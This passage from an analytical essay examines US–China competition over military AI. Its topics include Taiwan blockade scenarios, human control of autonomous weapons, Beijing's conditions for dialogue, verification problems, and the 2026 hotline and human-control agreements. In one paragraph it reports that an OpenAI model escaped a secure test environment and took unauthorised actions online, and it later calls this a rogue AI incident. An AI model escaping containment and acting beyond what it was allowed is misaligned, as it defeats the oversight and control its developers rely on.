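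It is also unclear whether Beijing would remove humans in the first place. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that leaders generally want to keep their options open in a crisis, and that militaries want weapons they can control. He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where an error would do the most damage, so his point is weaker for the drones and patrol ships that might enforce a blockade. According to another article in War on the Rocks, a government might automate anyway because a suicidal nuclear threat may be more believable if a computer controls the response.

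### Could AI deter an invasion?

Kahl thinks AI could make war over Taiwan less likely. In the Chivvis and Kahl podcast, he said that drones and AI decision aids had overwhelmingly favoured the defender in Ukraine, where both armies struggle to take territory. He wants the Pentagon to use similar tools to make a Chinese landing on Taiwan impossible. This is the idea behind Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and Hellscape, an American concept for defending the island with drones. Chinese leaders would be less likely to order a landing if they expected it to fail. But Kahl admitted that he could argue either side on whether AI makes a miscalculation more likely.

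His argument works much better for an invasion than for the blockade that Chivvis and Kavanagh imagined. Drones favour whoever can wait for the other side to move. China has to move troops across the strait in an invasion, but in a blockade the ships carrying supplies to Taiwan have to get through, and China could use its own drones against them. Drones might therefore make an invasion less attractive to Beijing and a blockade more attractive.

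The speed of AI-assisted war could also be destabilising. According to Horowitz, a government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly might adopt riskier nuclear procedures, such as launching on warning of an attack or letting local commanders decide whether to launch. But AI that spotted a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the matter. He expects the outcome to depend mostly on how confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, since a confident government has less reason to take risks with AI. In his 2024 chapter, Chivvis uses similar reasoning to argue that China's larger arsenal may have some benefit.

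### Human control of force

Kahl's plan for defending Taiwan relies on drones that can keep working when jamming cuts them off from their operators. In the Chivvis and Kahl podcast, he said that everyone would prefer to keep humans involved but that the war in Ukraine was pushing armies toward autonomy. Chivvis was worried about "getting carried away by how impressive the technology is". He thought most people would want a human to make any decision to kill or go to war. He also doubted that the United States had to follow the trend, and asked whether, as the strongest military power, it didn't "kind of set the terms of this".

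Kahl answered that humans should always decide whether to use force, and that a Pentagon directive drafted by his office requires human judgement over autonomous weapons. But he didn't think a person had to guide a weapon all the way to its target. The United States has long had a missile that can circle until an enemy radar switches on and then attack the radar without further instructions. Chivvis objected that the existence of such weapons doesn't make them a good idea. Kahl agreed and said the real test was whether commanders could trust a weapon to act as they intended, within the law and their own moral limits.

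Chivvis had asked about the decision to go to war, but Kahl mostly talked about the last part of a weapon's flight. The two can be hard to separate in a crisis, because a drone that picks the wrong target after losing contact could start the fighting. Kahl's test also depends on American commanders' trust in their own weapons, which Chinese officers would not share. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship by mistake, those officers would face the same uncertainty that troubled the experts in the workshop.

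Keeping a human in charge also helps little if that person believes whatever the machine reports. In the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 received a computer warning of an American nuclear attack and correctly reported it as a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on. Schneider, who interviewed Horowitz, concludes that killer drones are less dangerous than generals who trust their dashboards too much.

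### The South China Sea

Chivvis's AI scenario concerns only Taiwan. There is far less material on the South China Sea, where Chinese territorial claims conflict with American commitments to allies. In the podcast with Chivvis, Kahl named it as another place where a miscalculation could lead to war, but he didn't say how AI would affect a crisis there.

He described an exercise he runs for his master's students. They write memos advising the president in a South China Sea crisis, then ask one American and one Chinese AI model how China would respond to their recommendations. The two models give very different answers. Kahl also warned that a Chinese model may not mention the 2016 tribunal ruling that international law does not support China's main claim in the area.

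This classroom exercise illustrates Chivvis and Kavanagh's point about who builds the adviser, since officials who consulted a single model would not see how much its answer depended on where the model came from. It doesn't show which model is better at predicting Beijing's actions, because the Chinese model might reflect how Chinese officials think, or only what they say in public.

A malfunction could lead to retaliation in the South China Sea too, because that path doesn't depend on Taiwan's status. But the first people killed there might well be an ally's sailors, whereas Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's finding concerns the deaths of American troops.

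## The case for US–China talks on AI risk

A machine's mistake is dangerous partly because the other side cannot tell what caused it. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore ended their article on the blockade workshop by recommending something like an arms control regime for AI. It would set norms and acceptable uses for how the United States and its adversaries, especially China, develop and deploy the technology.

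### How norms could prevent a misjudgement

Chivvis and Kavanagh think the two governments could prevent some misperceptions in a crisis by agreeing in advance on what AI may do, because each would have less to guess about. They say a regime must include China to have a real impact. An agreement among American allies would not help Washington predict how a Chinese patrol ship is likely to behave. In the meantime, they advise American officials to keep working with whoever is willing.

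A norm could also backfire. Suppose both governments had promised never to let a machine open fire without a human order, and then the malfunction in the blockade scenario occurred. Washington would probably conclude that Beijing had broken its promise or that a Chinese officer had ordered the attack, and either would look worse than a malfunction. The norm would help only if Chinese officials could explain the incident quickly and Americans had some reason to believe them. Chivvis and Kavanagh say that a regime needs a way to check compliance, but their article doesn't propose a line of communication for accidents.

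In his chapter of the Chivvis and colleagues volume, Chivvis gives a broader reason to cooperate. He thinks joint work on AI norms would be good in itself and would help support the US–China relationship, as long as both sides act in good faith. But he presents this as a best case that depends on strong diplomatic channels. Neither text specifies which uses of AI the norms should forbid. This is a serious gap, because a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be far easier to agree on than a limit on how powerful a model may become.

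### Catastrophe or losing ground

Chivvis made a different argument in the Chivvis and Kahl podcast of November 2025. Most of what the United States could lose to China in AI, such as global influence or economic capacity, seemed to him important but not catastrophic, whereas he thought some dangers of AI itself could be catastrophic. He named terrorism, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and superintelligence, which Kahl had defined as AI smarter than the smartest humans. Chivvis suggested that Washington had "some give" that it could use to seek common ground with Beijing.

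He put this as a question, but he had been more direct a little earlier. When Kahl described young office workers losing their jobs to AI, Chivvis said the social and political risk was "to me an argument to take it slowly."

The argument assumes that the United States is far enough ahead of China to give something up. Chivvis said it was "pretty far ahead of China in all of those spheres", although Kahl had said it had a clear lead only in innovation. A narrower version of Chivvis's argument holds even if Kahl is right, because the most advanced models also carry the greatest risk of misalignment.

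Kahl mainly replied that competition also guards against a catastrophe, because military AI could help deter a war over Taiwan. Chivvis's comparison leaves this out. But Kahl's argument mostly supports buying drones and decision aids, which the Pentagon could do without racing toward superintelligence.

Kahl also doubted that either country would agree to slow down, because both see AI as essential to their prosperity and security. Chivvis answered that this was effectively what arms control is about. He has a point, since rivals sign arms control agreements to limit things they each want.

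Chivvis's question combined two separate proposals, holding talks and slowing down AI development. Kahl strongly supported talks but rejected a slowdown as unrealistic. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) likewise write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, went further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urging both governments to discuss the pace of development.

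In the same exchange, Chivvis described superintelligence as "very far in the future". He had already said that people should worry about it whether it was two years away or two hundred, so his argument didn't depend on the date. But later developments have made his estimate look less plausible. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. According to Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, OpenAI announced in September that it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped a secure test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet.

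Kahl had been more cautious than Chivvis, saying that rogue AI could become a serious concern within five years, but a mild case occurred ten months later. None of these systems is a superintelligence in Kahl's sense, but it is now hard to be confident that one is very far off.

A shorter AI timeline makes a catastrophe more pressing, but it also weakens Chivvis's claim that losing ground to China would not be catastrophic, since the first country to build a superintelligence might gain an advantage that the other could never reverse. His argument works best for AI that is dangerous but doesn't give either country a decisive advantage, such as a model that helps terrorists attack a power grid or make a pathogen, because neither government gains from that, whoever is ahead.

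### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi first agreed to hold official US–China talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They also restored military communications and resumed cooperation against fentanyl. In his 2024 chapter, Chivvis called the revived communication channels "a step in the right direction" and hoped they would lead to working crisis procedures by the mid-2030s, but he didn't mention the AI talks. In the Carnegie Endowment report, he and Hsia call the agreement to start those talks "no less important" than the meeting's other results.

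Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, laid the groundwork for the talks when he met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January 2024, and the two delegations met in Geneva that May. According to Singer, who works on AI at Carnegie, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In the same week, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, solar panels and semiconductors.

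Chivvis and Kavanagh, writing a month later, called the Geneva talks preliminary and warned that progress might remain slow. Others were already seeking more practical steps. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) suggested that the two countries borrow from past methods of reducing risk. The United States and China took more than two years to announce such a hotline.

The Biden administration's one concrete result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Peru, though Kahl told Chivvis that this happened at the G20. Kahl said it had taken years to get China to agree, and that he understood Xi had agreed partly as a favour to the departing Biden. Chivvis replied that agreeing was at least better than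 not agreeing.

In the Carnegie Endowment report, he and Hsia call the statement "a modest victory for strategic stability" and the first time China had accepted shared language on AI. "Modest" seems right. Neither side gave up much, because leaders have their own reasons to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, like the one involved in the blockade scenario's accident.

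### Beijing's conditions

Kahl's overwhelming impression was that Beijing regards dialogue as a favour to the United States and wants something in return. Beijing would discuss AI and strategic stability once Washington lifted its export controls, or AI and nuclear security once Washington promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but Chinese officials knew that the Americans would refuse.

Biden's defence officials told Chivvis and Hsia much the same about military talks. Their Chinese counterparts argued that better crisis communication would embolden the United States to take more risks near China, and that the best way to avoid a crisis was for American forces to leave. Chivvis and Hsia see reasons for this besides stubbornness. The Pentagon was then building up its forces near China's coast, and Chinese officers may have feared looking ineffective if they talked to the Americans and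 nothing changed. Even talks that had begun were easy to stop, as when Beijing suspended discussions on nuclear arms in July 2024 in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The fentanyl agreement shows that China can demand a concession without ruining a negotiation. Biden's team thought Chinese officials needed something to show their superiors, so it offered to lift sanctions imposed on a police forensic institute over repression in Xinjiang. American intelligence analysts had judged that lifting them would have only a symbolic effect on human rights. China then warned its chemical companies against trading in fentanyl ingredients, and the flow of those ingredients fell noticeably.

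Beijing has wanted looser US chip controls in exchange for commitments on AI safety, which would be much more than a symbolic concession. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. Nobody seems to have found a smaller concession that Beijing would accept.

Chivvis and Hsia advise future administrations to press for norms on the use of AI. They also say that China doesn't regard cooperation on American priorities as vital, and that American leaders shouldn't spend too much time trying to change its mind. Both pieces of advice can be right only if Beijing has its own reasons to want the norms.

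Kahl told Chivvis that a Communist Party "obsessed with control" has no interest in AI running amok or helping terrorists, even if it would align AI with different values. Singer offers some evidence that Chinese researchers share the concern. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. That is encouraging, but a laboratory's research doesn't show what the Chinese leadership would agree to.

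### Could anyone check an agreement?

Arms control usually requires each side to see what the other is doing. Kahl pointed out that inspectors can count bombers on a runway or missiles in a field, but can't easily monitor a technology that will be part of everything. Chivvis agreed that this was "a real problem" and offered no solution. In 2024 he and Kavanagh had named two further difficulties: private companies lead the field, and AI changes very fast. A government can make commitments about its own missiles more easily than about a model that a company will replace in a few months.

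Kahl's answer was to look for a few dangers that both countries would want to prevent. He cited two Cold War precedents, the joint American and Soviet effort to eradicate smallpox and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Both are good models for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but much weaker ones for restraining the two leading powers. Eradicating smallpox didn't require either superpower to give up an advantage over the other, and the treaty let both keep their nuclear arsenals.

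Singer proposes a way to begin talks without first solving verification. The two governments would start by comparing how they test AI models for extreme risks, including how they organise red teams, which deliberately try to make models misbehave. Neither would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. American officials would work closely with the companies that build the models, because those companies know the models best, but would keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

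This makes the companies' lead a source of expertise rather than an obstacle. But it would do little about the misperception that worried Chivvis and Kavanagh, because Washington would learn nothing about the software on a Chinese warship from comparing tests of commercial models.

Another objection is that AI arms control would harm the United States. A limit on the most advanced models restricts the leading country more, and if American companies obeyed it while Chinese laboratories cheated, the United States could lose its lead without becoming any safer. This is a strong argument against an unverifiable cap on AI development, but a much weaker one against talks about testing or a hotline for accidents. Chivvis uses the term "arms control" without saying what he would limit, so it isn't clear how much of the objection applies to him.

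### The talks of 2026

When Chivvis and Kahl spoke in November 2025, unofficial talks on AI were common, and Kahl had taken part in some. He wanted official talks but saw "zero appetite" for them in the Trump administration. He hoped that a trade deal might eventually make them possible.

Official talks resumed sooner than Chivvis expected. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 with AI on the agenda. The day before the leaders met, Singer argued that the timing was much better than in 2024, because both countries now had reason to take the extreme risks seriously. Chivvis's latest substantial work on the subject appeared in March, so assessments of these meetings come from others, including his colleagues.

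The main result came when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the leaders had agreed on that wording, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government still called it the AI Dialogue.

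Prescott, writing for the Carnegie program that Chivvis directs, thought the summit achieved very little. He said the hotline might be no more than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier answering each other's calls, and he cited reporting that China had been noncommittal about anything more formal. The Chinese government's statement endorsed a channel, which weakens that last point, but it gave no details of how one would work.

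Prescott was angrier about the timing, because the leaders were dining with technology executives in the same week that AI companies disclosed alarming failures. Kahl had predicted in 2025 that an incident was most likely to make governments slow down. The escape of OpenAI's model was such an incident, and the company paused, but Trump said after meeting Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

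In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Experience with earlier channels supports this. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in early 2023, American defence leaders repeatedly asked to speak to their Chinese counterparts, who declined because "the atmosphere wasn't conducive", according to the Carnegie Endowment report.

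A line to a vice premier might work better because it bypasses the military. Chivvis and Hsia found that Sullivan's private meetings with Wang got results from parts of the Chinese government that ordinary diplomacy couldn't influence. But those meetings took many hours over more than a year, and if a patrol ship had just opened fire, neither a vice premier nor a Treasury secretary would be likely to know why.

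Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at the APEC summit. Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In March, Chivvis and Hsia had attributed the lack of cooperation on AI norms mainly to China's reluctance and to weak bipartisan support in the United States. Eight months later, Trump was the one expressing reluctance in public. But Xi gave up little by making his appeal, and Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out an agreement between the two countries.

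Trump and Xi may already have agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said they had after he returned from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement because it would cover conventional weapons, and it would fit Chivvis's preference for human control of force.

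But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. An officer could be "involved" by approving every shot or by switching the system on that morning. After an accident, Washington and Beijing could each interpret the promise in its own favour.

The old dispute over chips could also interrupt the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts warn new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. If Beijing again makes concessions on chips a condition of talking about safety, the new dialogue could fail for the same reason as the one in Geneva.
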